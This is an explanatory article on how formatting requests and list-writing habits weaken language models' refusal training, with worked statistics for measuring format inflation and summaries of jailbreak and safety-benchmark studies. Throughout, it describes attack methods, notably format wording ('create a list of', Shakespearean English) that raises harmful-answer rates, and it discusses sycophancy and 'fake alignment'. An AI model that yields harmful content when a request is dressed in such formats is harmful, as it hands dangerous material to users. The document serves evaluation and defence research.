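# Why formatting habits such as list-writing can override a language model's refusal training

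## How models learn to refuse and how they learn to format

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Most of the models that companies offer to the public have gone through refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. A model that declines a harmful request put as a plain question will sometimes answer it when the user asks for the same content as a list, a poem, a piece of code or the single letter of a multiple-choice answer. In principle, the format of an answer, meaning its form rather than its content, should not affect whether the model refuses. The same training process produces both the habit of refusing and the habit of writing lists, so explaining why format does affect refusal requires knowing how a model learns each.

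### The stages of training

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each pick depends on all the earlier ones, so the first few have a great deal of influence on the rest of the reply. For example, the likely continuation is the rest of a refusal after "I cannot" and the first item of a list after "1."

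Training raises the probability of the text that developers want. For a request x and a desired answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to reduce

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability of the second token given the request and the first token. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the desired answer a high probability. The loss does not distinguish formatting from content, so the "1." that opens a list counts in the same way as the tokens of the fact that follows it.

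Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, applies this loss to ordinary documents, mostly web pages, with no request in front of them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the version with 7 billion weights, followed by about 0.1 trillion tokens of midtraining on a more selective mix and 0.05 trillion on a mix that included long documents. The versions that write out their reasoning then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

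Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on pairs of requests and good answers, so that the model replies to a request instead of continuing it. Preference optimization uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which the fine-tuned model writes two answers to one request and a human rater picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give each answer a score r. The scores are scaled so that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). If one answer leads by one point, raters choose it about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The paper instead proposes direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and uses the comparisons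 to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

### What refusal examples look like

In supervised fine-tuning, a refusal example pairs a harmful request with a short text that declines it. In preference optimization, it is a comparison that ranks the refusal above the harmful answer. The resulting refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two open chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and a Gemma model of similar size began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. These first few words are the refusal opening, and Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow when it changes little beyond them.

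Refusals in newer training recipes contain more than a stock phrase. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves part of the safety training ahead of fine-tuning. It generates its fine-tuning examples with a model instructed to refuse clearly and redirect the user to something legitimate. Half of the 10,000 records in its default fine-tuning mix come from safety prompts.

The share in general instruction data is far lower. Glass and Miron (2026), in *COMPORCA*, used a large language model to label all 4,233,923 examples of OpenOrca, a public dataset of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers, in five separate passes. All five passes labelled the answer as not fulfilling the request in 1.28 percent of examples, while any single pass did so in between 2.7 and 3.2 percent. Safety refusals are only a part of this, since the label also covers questions that nobody could answer from the material supplied, and Glass and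 Miron warn that the unanimous label misses some unfulfilled requests. The flagged answers are also short, averaging 216 characters against 504 for the rest, so they make up an even smaller share of the text.

Some developers remove refusals from their general training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a keyword filter that dropped answers containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" from an instruction mix, to keep the model from learning contradictory refusals. About 300,000 examples remained. A model trained this way learns to refuse mostly from a separate safety dataset, so the formats in that dataset matter more.

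### Where list-writing comes from

Language models see lists from the start of training. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used an automatic classifier to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Listicles, such as "top ten" articles, made up 3.1 percent of the corpus, or about 6 billion tokens. Tutorials, including recipes and do-it-yourself instructions, made up 3.6 percent, and pages that list a site's contents made up 7.9 percent. These figures are imprecise measures of list-writing because the classifier labels whole pages. It misses a numbered list in the middle of a blog post and counts a tutorial written in plain paragraphs. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of formats that would best serve two question-answering benchmarks, the resulting mix contained 20.3 percent tutorials and 5.7 percent listicles.

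Instruction data then link lists to particular words in a request. *LongForm* (2023) made training pairs from WikiHow tutorials by putting how-to questions into 18 templates, such as "What are some steps to", and using the tutorial's steps as the answer. Fourteen of the templates also state the number of steps. Similar material now appears before fine-tuning too, as in the long-document stage of *Olmo 3*, which includes synthetic exercises that call for flashcards, a quiz or a list of true or false claims.

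Training on the preferences of raters and reward models pushes a language model further toward visible structure. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting feature, with 200 pairs per feature. A judge with no preference would pick the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with a list in 75.75 percent of pairs and the version with bold type in 89.5 percent. Across six open preference models, the rates ranged from 50 to 93.5 percent for lists and from 37.5 to 99.25 percent for bold. Human votes from a public comparison site also favored formatting, though generally less strongly than GPT-4's choices did.

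Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons from which they had removed every example containing a list, and it chose lists 51 percent of the time. Adding list-favouring comparisons equal to 0.7 percent of the data raised that to 77.5 percent. They then used several reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already wrote many lists. DPO strengthened its formatting habits with every reward model, including the one trained without lists. In a separate experiment with a model that wrote fewer lists, methods that keep sampling and scoring fresh answers during training amplified the bias more than a single round of DPO did. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content.

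People share much of this preference for lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one of the two answers had list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. Preference models chose the structured answer in 89.5 percent of specially written pairs. Because the two figures come from different material, the gap between them overstates how much the models differ from people. On the specially written pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority about structure in only about 15 percent of cases, the lowest rate for any of the five features in the study. A developer therefore cannot dismiss the preference as simply an error in the reward model.

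Researchers are still working to measure and correct formatting bias in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bias by counting the bold markers in each answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers where people preferred the shorter one even though the longer one had at least as much formatting.

In the safety portion of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, Zhang and colleagues found that only the rejected answer contained a list in 8.36 percent of comparisons, and only the preferred answer did in 3.68 percent. For harmful requests, a flat bonus for lists would thus go to the wrong answer more than twice as often as to the right one.

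### Requested and default formats

A model may write a list because the user asked for one (a requested format) or because it tends to write lists unasked (a default format). There is much better evidence that requesting a list can weaken refusal than that a habit of listing does. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) tested requested formats on 36 models, but its experiments on formats acquired in fine-tuning used only a few models and small training sets. The rater studies do concern default formats, but they measure how often a model writes lists in reply to ordinary questions, not whether this habit makes it less likely to refuse.

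Researchers have also tested some sources of the habit better than others. Zhang and colleagues changed the preference data and watched the models' formatting change, which is direct evidence that later training can create or strengthen the habit. The evidence for pretraining is only a description of what web text contains. Wettig and colleagues trained models on different mixes of formats, but they measured accuracy on question-answering tasks and did not study refusal. The difference matters in practice because revising a preference dataset costs a developer far less than repeating a pretraining run.

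### The odds of refusing against listing

A short piece of algebra shows how the two habits meet. Preference training does not maximise reward alone. If it did, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

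objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the old probability as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. In the discussion of refusal, the prior is the probability a model gives to a continuation before refusal training. The formula starts from the fine-tuned model, so the old probability already reflects any refusals in the fine-tuning data. The example below assumes there were none.

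Take two possible answers to one harmful request, a refusal R and a harmful list L. Writing the formula for each and dividing one by the other removes Z(x), which is the same for both:

new(R) / new(L) = [old(R) / old(L)] × exp((r(R) − r(L)) / β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of refusing after training = log-odds before training + (r(R) − r(L)) / β

The last term is how much training pushes the model toward refusal. The equation also holds when R stands for all refusals and L for all harmful lists, as long as every answer within a group earns the same reward.

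As an invented example, suppose the prior odds of refusing a plain question are 1 to 20, and training supplies a push of 5, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148. The new odds are 148 to 20, so the probability of refusal is 0.88. If the user asks for a list instead, the prior odds might fall to 1 to 2,000, because text that asks for a list nearly always continues with one. The same push then gives odds of 148 to 2,000, a probability of 0.07. The model writes the list 93% of the time, even though the reward favours refusal as much as before.

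| Invented case | Prior odds of refusing | Push | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 to 20 | 5 | 0.88 |
| List request, same push | 1 to 2,000 | 5 | 0.07 |
| List request, larger push | 1 to 2,000 | 9.6 | 0.88 |
| Plain question, reward bonus for lists worth 2 | 1 to 20 | 3 | 0.50 |

The third row shows that full repair requires the multiplier to grow a hundredfold, from 148 to about 14,800. The last row covers the default format. If the reward model gives lists a bonus regardless of content, that bonus is subtracted from the push, and refusal weakens even when nobody asked for a list.

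When a request for a list makes a harmful answer more likely, the push toward refusal does not grow to match, partly because of how raters compare answers. The reward gap reflects how consistently raters prefer the refusal to the harmful answer, and the mention of a list gives them no reason to prefer it more consistently. They see only the two finished answers, not the model's prior odds of producing each.

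This would matter less if the push were large on all requests, which is possible. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their DPO runs, so a gap of one reward point yields a push of 10. By the formula, that is enough to raise the probability of refusal to 0.92 even from prior odds of 1 to 2,000. A low β also magnifies any bonus for lists. Refusal can therefore survive a list request, but only if the push is large on list requests as well as on plain ones.

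Finite training data put that in doubt. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and the language model is trained on a limited set of requests. If the harmful requests among them are mostly plain questions, the push toward refusal on a list request is extrapolated and may be weaker than on the requests that training covered. More training on the same requests may not help because, as Qi and colleagues observe, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces the harmful openings that would be penalised further. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which real training only approaches.

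### Two causes proposed in 2023

The two terms of the equation match two causes that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already proposed in *Jailbroken* to explain why safety-trained models still answered harmful requests when users rephrased or disguised them. The first cause was competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can set the first two against the third. In the equation, this corresponds to prior odds that run heavily against refusal. The second cause was mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle requests that nobody trained it to refuse. This corresponds to a push toward refusal that fails to carry over to those requests.

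To test the idea, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including role play, restrictions on wording, encoded text and unusual output formats, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main measure was the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. On 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing, GPT-4 answered 3 percent as written and 34 percent under a style constraint built around a structured data format. For Claude v1.3, the rates were 0 and 9 percent. One answer out of 32 is 3 percent, so small differences in these results mean little, but large ones are stronger evidence. For every request, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3.

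Control experiments supported the account. When Wei and colleagues kept an attack's form but replaced its key instruction with a neutral or opposite one, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 percent in one case and from 25 percent to zero in another. But they had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

Their scheme classes style constraints as competing objectives and unusual output formats as mismatched generalization. Lists fit the first category easily but the second less obviously, since they are a common format and fine-tuning will have included thousands of harmless requests for them. Mismatched generalization can explain a failure on lists only if the refusal examples in particular contain few of them, which a developer with access to the data can check by counting.

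Wei and colleagues expected both causes to persist in larger models. The training objective penalizes drift from the starting model at any size, so safety still trades off against that model's habits, and they suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining. Greater capability can even widen the mismatch. For example, GPT-4 read and answered some encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. The models in that study are long out of use, but researchers still refer to the two causes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both and attributes the mismatch to safety training that overfits the patterns in a limited dataset. It tests that explanation by combining techniques that a model resists when each is used alone.

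## Measuring how much a requested format weakens refusal

The algebra of prior odds shows how a request for a list could weaken refusal, but only an experiment can show how large the effect is in a real model. The basic experiment is a paired test. A tester sends a model the same harmful subject twice, once with format words such as "create a list of" and once without them, and the same judge scores both answers. The judge may be a person but is usually another language model, which decides whether an answer supplies the harmful content. The system instructions and sampling settings stay the same throughout. Then

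format inflation = harmful-answer rate with format words − harmful-answer rate without them

Xiao and colleagues call the difference ASR inflation, after the attack success rate (ASR) that most papers report. It is in percentage points, so a rise from 13 to 22 percent is an inflation of 9 points.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester puts 200 harmful subjects to a model in both wordings and gets these invented counts:

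| Invented counts | Refused without format words | Answered without format words |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with format words | 150 | 6 |
| Answered with format words | 24 | 20 |

With format words the model answered 44 requests, or 22 percent. Without them it answered 26, or 13 percent.

In 170 of the pairs the outcome was the same both ways, so those pairs give no sign of which wording draws more harmful answers. The evidence lies in the other 30. If format words made no difference, each of those 30 would be as likely to fall one way as the other, and a split near 15 and 15 would be typical. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

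χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

Here b is the number of requests that the model answered only when they included format words, and c is the number that it answered only when they did not. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 10.8 or more about one time in a thousand. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in model answers, uses a more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring. That version gives 9.6 here, which leads to the same conclusion.

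The pairing matters because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. If the tester had used 200 subjects with format words and a different 200 without, the rates could still have been 22 and 13 percent, but the difference might have come from the subjects. The equivalent statistic for separate sets is only 5.6, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the inflation is 1.6 to 16.4 points, compared with 3.8 to 14.2 for pairs.

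A reader cannot repeat this calculation from the two rates alone. The rates would also be 22 and 13 percent if the model had answered 44 requests only when they included format words, 26 only when they did not, and none both ways, but McNemar's statistic would then be 4.6. A tester should therefore publish all four counts.

Pairing also reduces the number of requests that a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalyzed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test needed fewer questions than a standard unpaired formula implied, by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala's formula, rewritten for a format test, is

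n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of pairs with different outcomes and δ is the inflation that the tester wants to detect. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. In the invented example d is 0.15. At that level, detecting an inflation of 9 points takes about 140 requests, and detecting one of 3 points takes about 1,300. If a test with 200 requests finds nothing, a small effect may still be there.

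### Why one answer per request is not enough

A model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one run and answer the identical request on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Across the 20 runs, the label changed for 18 to 28 percent of requests, depending on the model. When the temperature was fixed at 1 and only the seed varied, the label changed for 13 to 24 percent.

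Even at temperature zero, labels changed for 5 to 12 percent of requests. Larsen attributes this partly to small numerical differences between runs on graphics processors and partly to the judge. One model gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, but the judge labeled the answers inconsistently for 9 of those requests.

This randomness affects a paired test. If a model answers a request with probability q in either wording, one run of each wording will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Suppose q is 0.3 for 60 of the 200 requests and the model always refuses the rest. Chance alone would then produce about 25 disagreements, nearly as many as the 30 in the table. These would usually split fairly evenly, and seldom 24 to 6. But the extra disagreements enlarge the denominator of McNemar's statistic and can hide a smaller real effect.

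The remedy is to run each request several times in each wording and calculate the share of harmful answers for each wording. The difference between the two shares gives one value per request. A paired t-test on the 200 differences replaces McNemar's test, which needs a single yes or no for each wording. Ten runs of each of the 200 requests do not give 2,000 independent pairs, because runs of the same request have the same subject.

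Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the gain by splitting the variance of a test result in two:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the variance among answers to the same question, while pairing mostly reduces the variance between questions. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 problems, without pairing or averaging, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either technique alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from comparing models on coding problems, so the gain may differ in a refusal test.

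The right number of runs depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label from a single run with the majority label from five. They agreed for 98.7 percent of requests at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature 1, where even the majority label from three runs matched the label from five only 94.8 percent of the time. Testing at temperature zero therefore requires few runs, but it misses harmful answers that appear only occasionally at the settings people use. Those answers matter because a user can try again. Larsen puts the median expected number of tries before a full answer at two, among requests that a model had fully answered at least once in 20 runs. The average rate is therefore more informative than the majority label, which marks a request as safe even if the model answers it 4 times in 10.

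### The result on 36 models

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Xiao and colleagues applied the paired comparison to 36 models. They started with harmful requests from seven public test sets. Many of these requests already contained format words. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce each request to a phrase naming its harmful core, and they treated the words it removed as the format words. To limit other changes, they told GPT-4o to use only words from the original request.

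They then checked the phrases with an entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another, and read 100 random examples themselves. They dropped the 4 percent of requests from which GPT-4o had removed nothing. This left 2,134 pairs: 514 from AdvBench, 446 from MedSafetyBench, 417 from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), 260 from StrongREJECT, 200 from XSTest, 198 from HarmBench and 99 from MaliciousInstruct.

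GPT-4o judged answers from GPT-4o-mini and 35 open models with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters. Of the 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the original requests than to the bare phrases (paired t-test, p = 0.0002). Mistral models had the highest inflation, followed by the DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT families. Gemma and Llama models had little inflation, and some had negative inflation, meaning they gave harmful answers more often to the bare phrases.

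The p-value reflects how consistent the difference is across models, not how large it is. It is also somewhat too low if the test counted each model as an independent case, because models from one family share training data and methods. A very small positive inflation in a single model is weak evidence of an effect, since the margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way if 15 percent of the 2,134 pairs disagreed, as in the invented example. The broad pattern is still hard to attribute to chance because it recurs across most families and all seven test sets.

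The test sets differed in how much inflation they could reveal. On SORRY-Bench and on MedSafetyBench, 34 of the 36 models gave more harmful answers to the original requests than to the versions without format words. On XSTest, whose requests are bluntly harmful, models answered 3 percent of the originals on average, so removing the format words could lower the average rate by at most 3 points. A developer who tests only blunt requests may find no inflation because the model refuses nearly all of them however they are worded.

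Among the models tested, inflation had no significant correlation with size or release date, but the most recent of these models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's leading systems. Inflation was slightly higher when the format wording was longer, but the correlation was only 0.129, so length accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation between requests. Inflation was also higher in models whose attention mechanism gave more weight to the format words.

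Two other judges, Llama-Guard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, produced much the same pattern. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.767 and 0.858 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o, but all three judges could share a bias. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that model judges favored style over factuality and safety when they compared the quality of answers. Judging harmfulness is a different task, but a judge with a similar bias might score a neat list as more harmful than the same facts in loose prose.

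### Whether a bare phrase is still a request

Removing the format words from a prompt can also remove the request. For example, "Create a list of common houseplants" becomes "common houseplants", which doesn't ask for anything. A model might define the term or ask what the user wants to know. If the subject were harmful, a judge would probably score either reply as not harmful, although the model had not refused. The bare phrase would then have a lower harmful-answer rate even if the model were no more inclined to refuse it. Part of the measured inflation would therefore come from asking for something at all, rather than from asking for it in a particular format.

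The published examples partly support this concern. In one, a "how can I" question lost its question words, which are not a format. In another, a request lost a condition about the equipment available to the user, so the resulting phrase was less specific. The entailment check may miss such losses because a specific request normally entails a more general one. A phrase that leaves out detail would pass if the model checked only whether it followed from the original.

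However, Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which a Mistral model refused a phrase on its own but answered when "create a list of" came before it, so at least some of the inflation comes from lost refusals.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix controls the wording better. Xiao and colleagues prepared 50 harmful subjects by hand, added each of six standard format phrases to every subject in turn, and ran all the versions on the 36 models. They later used the same six phrases to test their remedy, SafeStyle.

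| Format | Verb in the added words | Average rise in harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| List | Create | 1.5 points |
| Code | Write | 3.5 points |
| Legal document | Create | 5.1 points |
| Poem | Write | 10.2 points |
| News story | Write | 13.4 points |
| Shakespearean English | Respond | 28.7 points |

The baseline was again the subject without format words, so the experiment does not fully remove the objection. But asking cannot be the whole explanation, because the code, poem and news versions all add the verb "write", yet their average rises range from 3.5 to 13.4 points. Adding "create" and the list words together raised the rate by only 1.5 points, so "create" alone could have raised it more only if the list words lowered it.

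That small rise also weakens the evidence that lists in particular undermine refusal. On 50 subjects, 1.5 points is less than one extra harmful answer per model. The result for 32 of 36 models covers every kind of format wording in the seven test sets, from articles to scripts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lists. Models also differed in ways the averages don't show. The Shakespearean wording raised the rate in 31 models, but the legal wording did so in only 16. A list request might still have a large effect on one model, and a developer has to test that model to find out.

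The basic SORRY-Bench set, from Xie and colleagues, contains 440 harmful instructions, and one of the benchmark's 20 rewordings turns them into questions. For example, an instruction to write a tutorial becomes a question about whether the model can teach the same thing. The question still asks for help but often drops the format words. For five of the eight models tested, the harmful-answer rate changed by 1 or 2 points, which could be chance. It fell by 8 points for Vicuna, 11 for OpenChat and 13 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The same Mistral version is among the 36 models, and its family had the highest format inflation. The loss of a request cannot explain this model's fall on SORRY-Bench, although the change from a command to a question might.

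A tester can separate the two effects by adding a plain request to each pair. For houseplants the versions would be:

- bare phrase: "common houseplants"
- plain request: "Name some common houseplants"
- list request: "Create a list of common houseplants"

The difference between the plain request and the bare phrase is the effect of asking. A better measure of format inflation is the difference between the list request and the plain request, which is the effect of the list wording. The judge should also record refusals separately from replies that are merely unhelpful. In fine-tuning experiments by Xiao and colleagues, training on requests that began "create a list to" raised harmful answers to matching requests much more than training on requests that began only with "create". This suggests that the list wording can matter apart from the command.

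### What other refusal tests add

Other researchers have also found that the wording of a harmful request affects refusal, but the studies below test different changes, and none repeats the comparison on 36 models. The remaining rewordings in SORRY-Bench include slang, misspellings, technical terms, persuasion, ciphers and translation, but no requests for a list. Technical terms raised the harmful-answer rate by 8 to 19 points in all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested. Slang raised it by 12 points in GPT-4o and lowered it by 11 in Mistral. Persuasion had much larger effects, up to 67 points in Gemma-7B, but it gives the model a reason to answer, so it changes the argument as well as the form. Results for one kind of rewording, or for one model, therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

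*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied all 20 rewordings to 17 systems and reports each system's average harmful-answer rate and its rate under the worst rewording. The paper presents these figures only as descriptions. The worst of 20 measured rates tends to be too high because the maximum reflects chance as well as real weaknesses. A tester who tries many formats faces the same problem, and can either retest the worst format on new requests or adjust the p-values for the number of comparisons, as *LLMAdBench* does with the standard Holm procedure.

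Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, came closer to testing a requested format. They put 520 AdvBench requests to seven open models and switched several elements on and off, including a template that told the model how to begin its answer. These changes shifted the harmfulness scores significantly. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated groups, even though both sets came from the same requests. Even so, most such studies do less analysis. Of 40 papers on model safety they examined, only 10 percent used statistics to analyze further the harmful-answer rates they reported.

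*Say It Differently* (2025), which tests emotional and social tones such as fear and curiosity, counts the effect differently. Besides the overall rate for each tone, it reports harmful answers that appeared with the reworded request but not with the neutral one. In the worked example, those are the 24 requests that the model answered only when they included format words. That count is useful for finding requests to examine, but it does not measure format inflation on its own, because random variation will always put some requests in this group. The 6 requests that the model answered only without format words show how many to expect.

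The same caution applies to *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026), which took about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had each refused and reworded every one 25 times. GPT-4o gave at least part of the harmful content in 4.4 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 5.3 percent. At least one of the 25 rewordings succeeded for 28 percent of the requests to GPT-4o and 32 percent of those to GPT-4.1. But a model that gave harmful answers at random in 1.5 percent of runs, whatever the wording, would also do so at least once in 25 runs for about 31 percent of requests. And because the study used only requests that the models had already refused, random variation could only add harmful answers.

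In Heverin's results, the kind of output requested mattered more than the style of rewording. Requests for the text of a ransom note succeeded in 16 percent of runs on GPT-4o and 24 percent on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never succeeded on either model. This gap may not be due to the difference between prose and code, because a ransom note and working malware also differ in how much harm they can do. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to request the same harmful content both as prose and as code.

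## Choosing test formats and scoring that do not mislead

A paired test changes the wording of a request and keeps the scoring the same, but test designers also have to choose an answer format. The model can write a free answer, which a judge reads, or give the letter of one of several options, which a program compares with a key. This choice can change a safety score by about 20 points on the same questions.

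### The same questions with and without options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two formats on 220 questions, each written with and without answer options, using five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered every version in two ways, once in a single call and once through software that put the full question to it three times and merged the answers. That gives 220 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 4,400 evaluations. The table combines both ways of answering because the software hardly changed the overall scores. Scores are the share of safe or correct answers.

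| Benchmark | What a high score means | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Resists agreeing with the user's opinion | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Avoids social stereotypes | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts | Knows facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
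| MMLU | Has general knowledge | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, models scored about 5 to 20 points safer when the questions came without answer options. On MMLU, which Gringras included as a control unrelated to safety, all five models scored lower without options. A judge that was lenient about everything would have raised the open-ended MMLU scores too, but each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient on the safety questions alone. Part of the MMLU drop came from three of the 50 questions, which still referred to the missing options. Excluding them shrinks the gap in the single-call runs from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

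The format changed which model scored better. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1 to 42.1 percent with multiple-choice options, but Opus 4.6 led by 75.0 to 60.0 percent without them. One explanation Gringras considers is that the multiple-choice version shows the model the flattering answer, while the open version leaves the model to write its own.

The experiment has two limits that keep its gaps of 5 to 20 points from being an estimate of format inflation. First, a program extracted the answer letters while a model judged the free answers, so the gaps reflect the scoring as well as the models' behavior. Gringras had a model audit 30 of the open-ended BBQ verdicts, and it found no leniency, but no person rescored the answers blind. Second, the benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, not refusal of dangerous requests. A larger study in the same paper adds a benchmark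 for over-refusal, in which 125 of the 500 requests call for a refusal, but Gringras left it out of the format experiment.

Software around a model can also change a question's format without the evaluator noticing. In the larger study, of 60,112 responses, one program split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then assembled a final answer. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points. In a sample of calls that Gringras traced, 75 of the 150 original questions contained answer options, but no more than 5 of the inputs for any one part did. Restoring the options recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

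### Fake alignment

*Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a gap between formats. It tested 14 models on two versions of safety questions about topics such as privacy and legality. In the open version the model wrote an answer, and in the multiple-choice version it had to choose a safe option over a harmful one. Every model scored at least 85 percent on the open version. On multiple choice, GPT-3.5-Turbo still scored 96 percent, but Baichuan2-13B fell from 100 to 45 percent and MOSS-SFT from 95 to 11 percent.

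Wang and colleagues attributed this to mismatched generalization, the second of the two causes that Wei and colleagues had proposed. They argued that during safety training the models had memorized the style of a safe answer to an open question without learning which content is safe. Two further results support this explanation. On 100 science questions, the same models averaged 76 percent with options and 82 percent without, so most of them could handle multiple choice. And when Wang and colleagues trained two of the models on safe answers to the open questions, both reached 100 percent on those questions, but one model's multiple-choice score rose by only 12 points and the other's fell by 4.

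The scoring probably exaggerated the gap. Wang and colleagues repeated each multiple-choice safety question with the options in different positions, and a model passed only if it chose correctly every time. A model that always picked the first option would fail every question, regardless of how safe it was. They don't mention using this rule for the science test. MOSS-SFT, which had the largest gap, also had the lowest score on multiple-choice science, at 52 percent, so its 11 percent on the safety questions may partly reflect difficulty with the multiple-choice format.

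### Why keyword scoring fails on lists and letters

The simplest way to score refusals is to search the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful answers and found that 14 used this method, sometimes alongside others.

The scoring method can change a study's conclusions. An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keywords to score the over-refusal benchmark, and the current version uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. Across 11,622 responses, Cohen's kappa between the two methods was only 0.35. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked. For example, DeepSeek weakened by 14.2 points on borderline requests under keyword scoring, but changed by 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the judge. The rate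 at which intermediate steps leaked information was 39.3 percent with keywords and 4.4 percent with the judge. Only the fifth finding, a drop in over-refusal, stayed about the same. All five findings come from the larger study of software around models, not from the format experiment.

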